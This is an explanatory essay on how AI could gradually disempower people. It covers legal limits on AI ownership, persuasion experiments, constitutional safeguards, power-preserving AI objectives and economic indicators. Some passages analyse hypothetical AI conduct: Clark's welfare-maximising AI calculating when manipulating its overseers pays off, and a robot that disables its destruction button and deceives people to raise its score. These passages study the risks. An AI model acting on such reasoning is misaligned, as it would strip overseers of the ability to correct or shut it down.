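Drago and Laine suggest that people could also use AI to negotiate contracts among many parties, which would otherwise be too slow and expensive. The staff of ten insurers could use it to agree on common demands before any of them lost their jobs. An automated system might then enforce the contract, for instance by paying the staff their shares as soon as a company automated a certain number of posts.

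The same tools might make it easier to slow AI development. Countries are reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, but Drago and Laine think an AI auditor could examine secret information and reveal only whether a country had complied with a treaty. In the earlier game between two countries, if such an auditor raised the chance of catching a cheat from 50 to 90 per cent, the confidence each country needs in the other would fall from 60 to about 37 per cent. Both countries would first have to trust the auditor, and nobody has yet shown that rival powers would.

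Better coordination also helps people with bad intentions. Hadshar points out that a tool for organising citizens could help plotters organise a coup. Powerful states might use AI to enforce a deal that permanently divided the world's resources between them. AI-enforced agreements should therefore have an end date or a public procedure for changing them. Forecasts and contracts also help only people who can still act on them. A former claims handler, for example, may know which law would help but have nothing to offer in exchange for it.

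### Limits on what AI may own, sign or decide

Drago and Laine propose banning AI from owning assets or sitting on company boards, to keep people at the top of the economy. They admit that the ban sounds silly now, but want to establish the principle before companies have a reason to resist it.

Some American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho's, passed in 2022, also covers animals and objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI from owning property or managing a company.

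Denying AI systems legal personhood does not stop them from doing business. Most American states have a law that lets two computer programs make a binding contract without human review, although the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could also set up a company whose rules require it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company. The program would then control the company and any property it owned. Other scholars dispute whether courts would accept this, but an AI-run business could get around a ban more simply by paying someone a small fee to be its director and sign whatever the AI recommends.

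A better law would be based on who controls a company in practice. It might require each company to have human owners who receive its profits and can dismiss its managers, and limit how many boards one person can sit on. Even then, Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a restriction costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and countries without such restrictions may grow faster. Rules that require a person to approve important decisions face the same pressures.

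In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, but not vote. They argue that an advanced AI with its own goals has a reason to attack first, because people can switch it off or retrain it at any time. That threat in turn gives people a reason to switch it off sooner. If both sides could make enforceable bargains, they would gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting.

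The argument depends on people having something to trade. An AI might gain 10 a year from trading with people, or 50 once by robbing them, which would end the trade. It does better to stay honest if it expects the trade to last more than five years. If human work loses most of its value and the trade is worth only 1 a year, the AI would have to expect it to last more than 50 years. The protection is therefore weakest when people need it most, unless the AI also values the legal system for protecting it from other AIs.

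Rights for AI would also make gradual disempowerment more likely in one way, because AIs that can own property could come to hold most of the world's wealth. If AIs mostly do what their owners want, people already live in peace with them, and granting rights would add this risk for little benefit. The case for rights is stronger if AIs with their own goals will exist anyway, because a ban on ownership gives them no reason to respect human laws. Governments could first let AIs make limited contracts, since extending an AI's rights later would be much easier than taking back its property.

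### Where do voters' preferences come from?

How well elections protect people depends on what shapes voters' opinions. Even perfect elections would not help much if AI companies decided what voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would make the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture.

Nobody forms opinions alone, so influence is not wrong in itself. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In principle, a voter loses nothing by changing their mind after hearing a good argument from an AI.

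In practice, people may not be able to tell the difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's opinions on British policies 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence on average and AI by 21 pence.

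AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who heard more of them were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

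These results suggest that whoever has the best AI could win many contests for public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access would not solve the problem, because the companies that build AI could still decide which positions it will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer groups. But most of the effect wore off. The shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. An AI might have to keep talking to people to keep them persuaded.

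Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could secretly change people's political views. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to sit through an argument.

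Evidence from real campaigns also points to reach as the main obstacle. One Democratic firm told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 midterms and had over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, most of them Republican. The Democrats won easily, though the advertisements may have won some votes, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. Even so, Tadepalli (2026) is right that the superhuman persuasion seen in experiments has not yet had a visible effect outside them (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

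So covert persuasion by chatbots looks like a smaller threat to elections than many people feared. The experiment is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which could take decades, because it lasted only eight weeks and concerned one policy, which participants may not have discussed often. If a million voters switched sides because every popular chatbot leaned the same way, that could decide a close election, even if they were only 1 per cent of the electorate. The experiment also didn't test whether AI companions and entertainment change what people care about, for example by making politics seem dull. Hadshar worries less about the public than about judges and journalists, who may rely on AI to summarise more information than they could read.

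Labelling AI would not solve this. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by AI. Their support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study of 2,500 people in which AI writing assistants changed users' views even when researchers warned them about the bias. More specific information may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people changed their minds less when a notice disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. One version of the notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose. Laws should therefore require companies to disclose what they have told an AI to promote and who paid for the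 promotion, as well as that it is an AI.

### What to entrench, and whether it would hold

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary law, usually by putting it in a constitution. The rules that most need entrenching are those a government would gain most by removing once it no longer needed its citizens. They include regular elections, independent courts with guaranteed budgets, and limits on who can command automated police and soldiers. Drago and Laine also suggest a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs. A ban on ownership by AI should also be passed early, before AI-run companies are rich enough to lobby against it.

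Other reforms should stay easy to change. Nobody knows yet which kinds of AI mediator or forecasting market work best, and entrenching a bad one could be worse than having none. Sahoo warns that governments could build the values of the 2020s into AI systems and leave later generations unable to revise them. Constitutions should protect people's ability to make decisions without settling most of those decisions in advance.

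There may be a good time to act if AI replaces office workers first. Hadshar thinks manual work could then become more valuable for a while. Electricians and builders might have more bargaining power than before, although office workers such as claims handlers would already have lost theirs. Constitutional change can also be fast when people agree. The American states took about 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age.

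But constitutions often fail. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that since 1789 they have lasted 19 years on average. Requiring a large majority doesn't always help either. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. The vote met the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, but the Nazis had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote.

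Norway is a more hopeful case, but Hadshar wonders whether its democracy has lasted partly because the country depends less on oil than other oil producers do. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Institutions would be under more strain in a state that got nearly all its revenue from AI than they have ever been in Norway.

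Sahoo simulated how long people would keep the capacity to challenge AI's decisions. Without protection, they lost it for good within 15 to 20 years. With formal rights to contest decisions and guaranteed attention for important problems, they kept it for 25 to 35 years. The exact numbers mean little, because they come from an invented model in which lost capacity becomes too hard to rebuild. Sahoo's proposals, such as prevention budgets that only a large majority can change, go further, but they too would need someone to enforce them.

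Entrenchment is most likely to hold if several powerful groups would lose by breaking it. Opposition parties want another chance to win, regional governments want to keep their authority, and companies want courts to protect their contracts. These groups can defend a constitution even if most voters have no jobs, but they might also agree to ignore those voters. Citizens would be safer if they also kept property or public voting rights in AI companies, and if no single person could command the machines that had replaced soldiers and officials.

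## Can AI systems be designed to preserve human power?

Constitutions and courts restrain AI from the outside, and they work only while somebody enforces them. Some researchers want to build the restraint into the AI itself by giving it the goal of keeping people powerful. An AI with the simpler goal of making people's lives go well could pursue it faithfully and still leave people with very little say.

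### Why a benevolent AI might manage its overseers

Suppose a government gives an AI the goal of maximising the welfare of 50 million citizens, and lets 50 officials overrule it. The AI has no reason to kill or impoverish the citizens, because their welfare is its goal. But if it is confident in its judgement, it expects the citizens to be worse off whenever the officials overrule it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that such an AI would have a reason to make overruling rarer, and could do so without hurting anyone. The officials might keep their power to overrule the AI but never use it, because it had made itself so useful that nobody dared to interfere, or because it controlled what they read.

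Whether this is worthwhile for the AI depends on the costs. Clark calculates how much better a response *i* does than simply obeying:

*R*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ × Δᵢ − *c*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ × (*d*′ᵢ − *d*)

Here *d* is the loss the AI expects from being overruled, Δᵢ is how much of that loss it avoids if the response works, *q*ᵢ is the chance that it works, and *c*ᵢ is the loss from the attempt itself. The chance that the officials notice and clamp down is *p*ᵢ, and *d*′ᵢ is the loss from the clampdown.

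Suppose the AI could achieve 100 points of welfare, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the officials will overrule it and lose 20 of them, so the expected loss, *d*, is 2. A campaign to influence the officials uses up 0.1 points, has an even chance of recovering 1.5, and has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a clampdown that raises the loss from 2 to 40. The expected net gain is 0.75 − 0.1 − 0.38 = 0.27, so the campaign is worthwhile. If the chance of a clampdown were 2 per cent, the AI would do better by obeying.

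Manipulating the officials may reduce their welfare, but this barely matters if the goal is total welfare, with everyone weighted equally. The 50 officials are a millionth of the population, so even if manipulation wiped out all their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.0001 points.

The argument fails if the goal gives enough weight to self-government. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for example, counts control over one's political environment as part of well-being. On that view, manipulating 50 officials harms all 50 million citizens. Clark accepts this, but expects developers to train AI on welfare they can measure, which may exclude self-government. The argument also fails for an AI that is unsure of its goal or expects the officials to catch its mistakes, because such an AI gains from keeping them alert.

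Nobody knows whether advanced AI will be as confident as Clark assumes. If it is, gradual disempowerment doesn't require the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since one AI with a good goal and no rivals could leave people with authority in name only. This would also be hard to spot, because officials who rarely intervene may have good reason to trust the AI or may have been manipulated by it, and the two cases look the same from outside.

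### Counting what people could do

An AI could instead aim to keep people able to pursue many different goals, so it would not have to decide what is good for them. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure, called empowerment, of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is a free choice between two outcomes.

But many outcomes don't matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches that control nothing they care about. Another freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. The first assistant scores 9 bits of empowerment and the second only 3.7.

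It also matters whose power the AI protects. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated small grids containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes to clear or block paths. They trained the assistant to help only the user, and did not train it to get in the bystander's way. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the set-up, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

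*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an AI objective that takes everyone into account and depends on the goals people can reach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) extends this objective and derives most of the formulas from axioms. One axiom is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one counts as an improvement.

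### One person's power

The formulas describe a robot, *r*, and a set of people, *H*. A state, *s*, is a complete description of the situation, and *s*′ is the state that comes next. A goal, *g*, is a set of states that a person, *h*, might want to reach, and *G*ₕ lists all the goals that person might have. The robot doesn't guess which goal is the real one. E means the average over whatever is uncertain, Σ means a sum, and ^ means "to the power of".

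The robot starts with a model of how people behave. In the 2025 version, someone who wants *g* chooses among their actions like this:

πₕ(*s*, *g*) = νₕ × πₕ⁰(*s*, *g*) + (1 − νₕ) × βₕ-softmax for *Q*ₕ(*s*, *g*, ·)

The result, πₕ, gives the probability of each action. With probability νₕ the person follows habit, πₕ⁰, which includes social norms. Otherwise they compare their actions, and their chance of choosing action *a*ₕ is proportional to e^(βₕ *Q*ₕ), which is what "softmax" means. If βₕ is large they nearly always find the best action, and if it is zero they choose at random. *Q*ₕ is how promising an action looks to them:

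*Q*ₕ(*s*, *g*, *a*ₕ) = E min E [*U*ₕ(*s*′, *g*) + γₕ *V*ₕ(*s*′, *g*)]

*U*ₕ is 1 if the next state achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. *V*ₕ is the average of *Q*ₕ over the person's likely next actions, and γₕ, a number just below 1, makes later success count for less. The first E averages over μ₋ₕ, what the person expects other people to do, and the second averages over chance. Between them, "min" picks the least helpful action in *A*ᵣ(*s*), the set of actions that the robot has not promised to avoid. Assuming the worst case gives the robot a reason to make promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The 2026 version works with any model that predicts how people with a given goal behave.

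The robot then estimates how well the person could reach each goal:

*C*ₕ(*s*, *g*) = 1[*s* ∈ *g*] + 1[*s* ∉ *g* ∪ *S*⊤] × γₕ × E *C*ₕ(*s*′, *g*)

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and *S*⊤ is the set of final states. So *C*ₕ is 1 once the person has reached the goal and 0 if a final state comes first. Otherwise it is the average of *C*ₕ in the next state, multiplied by γₕ. The average depends on how the person (πₕ), other people (π₋ₕ) and the robot (πᵣ) behave. If γₕ is 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores about 0.90.

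The person's power, in bits, combines these scores for all the goals in *G*ₕ:

*I*ₕ(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*ₕ(*s*, *g*)^ζ

Someone who can choose freely among four goals and is certain to reach whichever they choose has 2 bits. The parameter ζ is set above 1 to give more weight to reliability. With the suggested value of 2, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success give 0 bits, the same as one certain goal.

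Because people make mistakes, giving them more options can reduce their power. Suppose βₕ is 2 and each option leads directly to a different goal. With six options, the person picks the one they want 60 per cent of the time and has about 1.1 bits of power. With 20 options, they pick it 28 per cent of the time and have about 0.65 bits, so a robot with this objective would offer six.

### Adding up people, time and risk

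The robot combines everyone's power at one moment into a single number:

*P*(*s*) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ *I*ₕ(*s*))

The sum runs over everyone in *H*, and the parameter ξ > 0 sets how strongly the objective favours the weakest. The table shows *P* for two people, Ana and Ben, when ξ is 1 and each can reliably reach every goal open to them.

| Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Total power in bits | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
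| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 2 | 7 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | −0.02 |
| 64 | 3 | 7.6 | 1.52 |

The robot's objective ranks four goals each for Ana and Ben above 64 for Ana and two for Ben, even though the uneven split has a much larger total. If Ben had only two, no number of goals for Ana would make the split rank above four each. But the objective doesn't require equality, and it ranks 64 for Ana and three for Ben well above four each.

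This protection weakens when many other people stand to gain. Suppose everyone can reach two goals, and one person loses one of them and so has no choice left. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* other people can make up for this loss if *k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, the guarantee covers gains to only one other person, and covering gains to a million would take a ξ of about 20. Setting ξ to 1 works better against gradual disempowerment, in which many people lose power and a few gain it. For example, no gain to one person could make up for a thousand people losing their last choice.

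The robot's choices also depend on how resources turn into power. It would usually divide money equally between two people, but if each extra pound brought much more power than the last, it might give everything to one of them. That is a worry in an economy where AI brings the largest returns to those who already own the most.

Long-term power adds up *P* over time and allows for uncertainty about the future:

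*L*(*s*ₜ) = −log₂ E [ ( Σ γᵣ^(*u* − *t*) × 2^(−η *P*(*s*ᵤ)) )^ρ ]

Here *s*ₜ is the state now, and the sum covers every time *u* from now on. The robot's discount factor γᵣ, which is between 0 and 1, makes the distant future count for less. The other two settings, η and ρ, are positive. A larger η favours steady power over power that comes and goes, and a larger ρ favours certainty. When ρ is 1, an even chance of 0 or 2 bits of long-term power counts as about 0.68 bits, which is less than a guaranteed 1 bit. The 2025 version is essentially the same with ρ fixed at 1.

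Finally, the robot chooses what to do:

πᵣ(*s*)(*a*ᵣ) ∝ ( E 2^(−*L*(*s*′)) )^(−βᵣ)

The left-hand side is the probability that the robot takes action *a*ᵣ, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot is more likely to take actions that lead to more long-term human power, and βᵣ sets how much more likely. Heitzig and Potham limit βᵣ because a robot that always took the top-scoring action might exploit flaws in the measure.

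### What the simulated robot did

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and the square they wanted to reach, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot had no information about which square this was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

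The result is encouraging for such a simple world, because nobody had told the robot to open doors or rewarded it for doing so. But the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot would share power between people. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

Calculations for other simple cases suggest that the robot would mostly behave helpfully. For example, if a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation once before acting. It would also tend to follow social norms, since people get more done when they can predict one another.

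A less comfortable prediction is that a robot with a pause button and a button that destroys it would usually disable the second, because destroying it would permanently end its help. In one example, where the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. Much as with Clark's benevolent AI, the more useful the robot is, the more reason it has to stop people switching it off.

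The robot might also deceive people. In another example, two people each have a 75 per cent chance of success if both cooperate. If each knew what the other would do, one would be certain to succeed and the other would have a one-in-three chance. The robot would score higher on its own measure if it convinced each of them that the other was about to let them down, because both would then cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising false beliefs, though they aren't sure that such deception is always bad.

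The objective also allows relative disempowerment, because it doesn't stop the robot from becoming more powerful than the people it serves. For example, the robot might open boxes of switches, some with labels that people can read and some with labels that only the robot can read. It hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing those over would waste time. The people gain options with every box, but their share of control shrinks.

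### What the measure could miss

This measure of power depends on which goals are listed. Suppose one person's list has 1,000 goals, each to watch a different television programme, and one more, to help change the government. If the person can reach all of them and then loses the political one, their measured power falls by only about 0.001 bits, and a single new programme would make up for it. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the measure can be distorted when some kinds of goal come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

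Much political power is also collective. A single voter can hardly ever change a government, so losing the vote would barely affect that person's score. According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, the measure could include the power of groups, but the main formulas leave it out.

The measure also gives the robot no reason to avoid influencing what people want. Because the measure covers all possible goals, the robot neither gains nor loses by persuading people to want whatever is easiest to provide. If everyone stopped caring about politics, their scores would stay the same as long as they could still take part if they wanted to.

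The robot also needs an accurate model of the world and of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have. They want independent researchers to look for such faults.

Computing the measure exactly requires going through every possible state, and a world with just 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion of them. Neural networks could learn an approximation, but the learning might not settle on one answer. Even a case with one person, one goal and two states can have three different solutions.

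Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive check on systems already in use. It compares how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often the same outcomes would satisfy a goal picked at random. They intend it for monitoring and don't claim that any of the measures they study would be a safe goal for an AI.

### Why would a company use it?

An insurer buys AI to make money. An AI that maximised everyone's power might help claimants argue against the company, so the insurer would lose out to rivals whose AI favoured its owner.

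Heitzig and Potham mention a version that companies might accept more easily, in which the AI would serve its employer but could not take actions that it predicted would reduce people's long-term power. A law could impose this limit on every insurer so that none gained by ignoring it, but inspectors would need a way to check the AI's estimates.

Even so, the limit might not protect the claims handlers. Suppose automation cuts the number of goals open to each of 2,000 handlers from 64 to 32, while lower premiums raise the number from 64 to 65 for each of a million customers. When ξ is 1, the customers' small gains outweigh the handlers' losses almost eight to one, and *P* rises. Each company's automation could pass the test this way, even if the combined effect across companies left most people with little power. To prevent that, each AI would have to predict what all the others would do.

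### Aligning institutions as well as AI

Kulveit and colleagues recommend system-wide alignment as a field of research that tries to deal with such combined effects directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea more specific. It proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value, both at the same time. Its co-authors include Heitzig and Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud.

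The "stack" is the series of levels between a person and the wider economy. Someone joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The recommendation software measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Insurance has a similar stack. A customer whose house has flooded wants their life back to normal, while the claims software tracks how fast it closes the file, the directors the cost per claim, and investors the profit. An AI could be perfectly aligned with any of these measures and still fail the customer.

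Edelman and colleagues see two further obstacles. People may struggle to express goals they share. For example, political pressure can turn a debate about schools into one about test scores, leaving the shared goal of raising creative or well-rounded citizens unstated. Laws also take years to change, while technology changes much faster.

Edelman and colleagues put part of the blame on how institutions record what people value. A record of someone's choices doesn't distinguish what they care about from what they are addicted to. Written principles are easy to interpret in different ways. For example, an AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, or refuse so that the student learns. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which also record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values.

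One existing method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews cover what people would consider when making such a choice, rather than slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Developers can then use the answers as a target for training AI.

Thick models might show that people care more about having a say in government than about having a thousand television programmes to choose from. But they require an AI to understand what things mean to people, a requirement Heitzig and Potham deliberately tried to avoid. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. But one version excludes anything that is only a means to an end, such as getting rich. Bargaining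 power might be excluded for the same reason. Institutions could then respect everything the model counts as a value and still leave people powerless.

Heitzig and Potham have specified a complete objective that programmers can already run in a very small world, but a realistic world model, a defensible list of goals and trials with real people are still research aims. Edelman and colleagues have specified what a good record of values should do and identify at least one way of collecting it. They describe five uses, including fairer negotiation between AI agents, markets that preserve what people find meaningful, and regulators that can keep up with AI. But they call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and say few implementations exist. Getting institutions to act on such records is harder than collecting them. An insurer could know exactly what its customers value after a flood, but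 its investors might still judge it by its profits.

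## Can a loss of human influence be measured early enough to act?

Many responses to gradual disempowerment depend on timing. A pause in AI development helps most after the first large job losses and before most workers have lost their bargaining power. A claims handler who wants shares in the insurance company has to ask while the company still needs claims handlers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, has to become law before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. People therefore need an indicator that changes early enough for them to act.

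Economic growth is no use for measuring a loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with fast growth and apparent prosperity, which could hide the loss. Suppose a country's output rises from $100 billion to $300 billion over twenty years, while the amount that goes to its people rises from $60 billion to $90 billion. If the population stays the same, people are on average 50 per cent richer, but their share of output has halved, from 60 per cent to 30 per cent.

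Something a little like this happened in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), while workers' share of business output hit a record low.

### What the labour share can show

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. If it falls, companies may be depending less on workers, and households have less of the spending power that makes companies care what households want. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 per cent for American non-farm businesses in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed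 between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

A broader measure, covering the whole economy, also reached a record low in the same quarter. Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, from a peak of about 58 per cent in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Domestic corporate profits rose to a record 13.2 per cent.

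US workers' share of GDP began falling decades before chatbots existed, so AI cannot explain the whole decline. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas, and mentions AI only as a possible recent factor. The steep fall since the beginning of 2025 is consistent with an effect of AI, but a boom in profits for other reasons could also reduce workers' share. The cause may matter less than the fall itself to someone worried about bargaining power, but it matters a great deal for choosing a response, because pausing AI would not restore the unions.

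The labour share can also mislead about who gains. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026) reports that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Computers wear out quickly, so heavy investment in them can lower the labour share without making owners any richer. Workers also receive some of the profits through their retirement accounts. But the salaries of chief executives and AI engineers count as labour income, so large raises for them could hide the loss of many claims handlers' wages.

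Comparing countries is even less informative. Labour's share of GDP is 29.6 per cent in Ireland and 30.2 per cent in Saudi Arabia, according to International Labour Organization figures reported in *Ücretin GSYH'deki payı Türkiye'de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026), yet Irish citizens have far more political influence than Saudi citizens. Ireland's share is low largely because multinational companies book profits there.

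Official figures also change after publication. The American labour share for the second quarter of 2026 first came out at 52.9 per cent and was later estimated at 52.8. The government then revised its accounts back to 2021. The revised second-quarter figure must be at least 53.0 per cent, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics now calls the third quarter's 53.0 per cent the lowest ever. A law triggered by a share below 53 per cent would have taken effect in the summer and lost its justification in the autumn. The third-quarter figure is preliminary too, with a revision due on 8 December.

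An average over several years would fluctuate less but show a decline later. If the share fell by one percentage point a year, a four-year average would cross any given threshold about a year and a half after the share itself did.

### How much work do people hand over?

The labour share of income would not change if an insurer kept paying managers who no longer made any real decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want to know what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends unsupervised, and how much of national output comes from AI. National accounts can't currently provide the last figure because they count what a company earns by using AI as the company's income.

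AI companies have data on how people use their products. In Anthropic's Economic Index, augmentation had risen to 52 per cent of tasks by early 2026, so users seem to have handed over a smaller proportion of their work. But the amount of delegated work can grow while the proportion shrinks. If people hand over 50 of 100 tasks one year and 135 of 300 the next, the proportion falls from 50 to 45 per cent, although AI does almost three times as much on its own. Counting tasks also gives writing a birthday poem the same weight as deciding to close a factory. And the figures cover only one company's users, so they can't show how much of a country's work people have delegated.

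In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Boudreaux stresses the trend in these measures because each step can be reasonable even if thousands of them together leave no person making the decisions.

Override rates, the share of an AI's decisions that human reviewers reverse, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an insurer's AI makes 1,000 mistakes a day and reviewers correct 800 of them. A year later they correct only 80. The AI may have improved and now make only 100 mistakes, with reviewers still catching 80% of them. Or it may still make 1,000, and reviewers may have stopped looking closely. The override rate is the same in both cases, so the company would have to plant known mistakes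 to tell which had happened.

Another possible way to measure a loss of influence is to survey workers. *I started with a workplace question* describes a survey in which people who used AI every day reported the strongest signs of dependence, such as deferring to its output and struggling to do tasks without it. This is weak evidence that AI use causes dependence, since people who already find a task hard may use AI more.

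### Political and cultural signs

The political and cultural indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose are further from being usable.

| Indicator | What a change might show | Evidence available in 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of laws | People can't follow the rules without AI | The published laws | Laws can grow longer for reasons unrelated to AI |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | The state needs fewer people who could refuse an order | Partial, because governments keep much security work secret | A minor official role can hide heavy reliance on AI advice |
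| Whether democratic procedures still change outcomes | Voters are losing explicit influence | Expert ratings of democracy | The ratings don't separate AI from other causes |
| Share of popular content that AI makes | People are losing influence over culture | Estimates from software that guesses what AI wrote | Some people direct AI closely, while others copy its ideas by hand |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | AI is replacing people as a source of beliefs and support | Studies of chatbot conversations | Someone may rely on AI for comfort and still think independently |
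| AI's ability to persuade people or invent ideologies | AI could change what people want | Experiments on persuasion | Effects in experiments can be much larger than in ordinary life |

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates democracies, counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 becoming more democratic. Coups, wars and ambitious presidents can weaken democracy without AI, so falling ratings don't necessarily mean that AI is reducing human influence. Missing a real loss of influence may be a more dangerous error. Sahoo describes a future in which elections take place on time and the winners approve whatever an algorithm recommends. A rating based mainly on whether elections were free would miss this.

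Comparing what voters want with what governments do would be a better measure, but only if AI has not changed what voters want. A government whose AI had persuaded most people to support its plans would appear perfectly responsive. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the reflexivity problem. People judge culture by preferences they got from it, so they may experience a harmful shift as a change of taste rather than a loss. The paper concludes that consultations, boycotts and elections are not enough to protect culture, because they all rely on people noticing the loss.

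People may notice losing a job or a vote more easily than a change in culture. So if AI changes culture first, the indicators easiest to collect will probably show the loss of influence late.

### RAND's model of collective agency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a number from 0 to 1 as shorthand for how much influence humanity has. The paper acknowledges that this number doesn't show how the influence is distributed. A value of 0.5 could describe a world where everyone has some influence or one where half the population has all of it.

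*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) looks at who can settle a decision. Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity to set and pursue everything else that people value. The model covers the agency that people exercise together and draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive.

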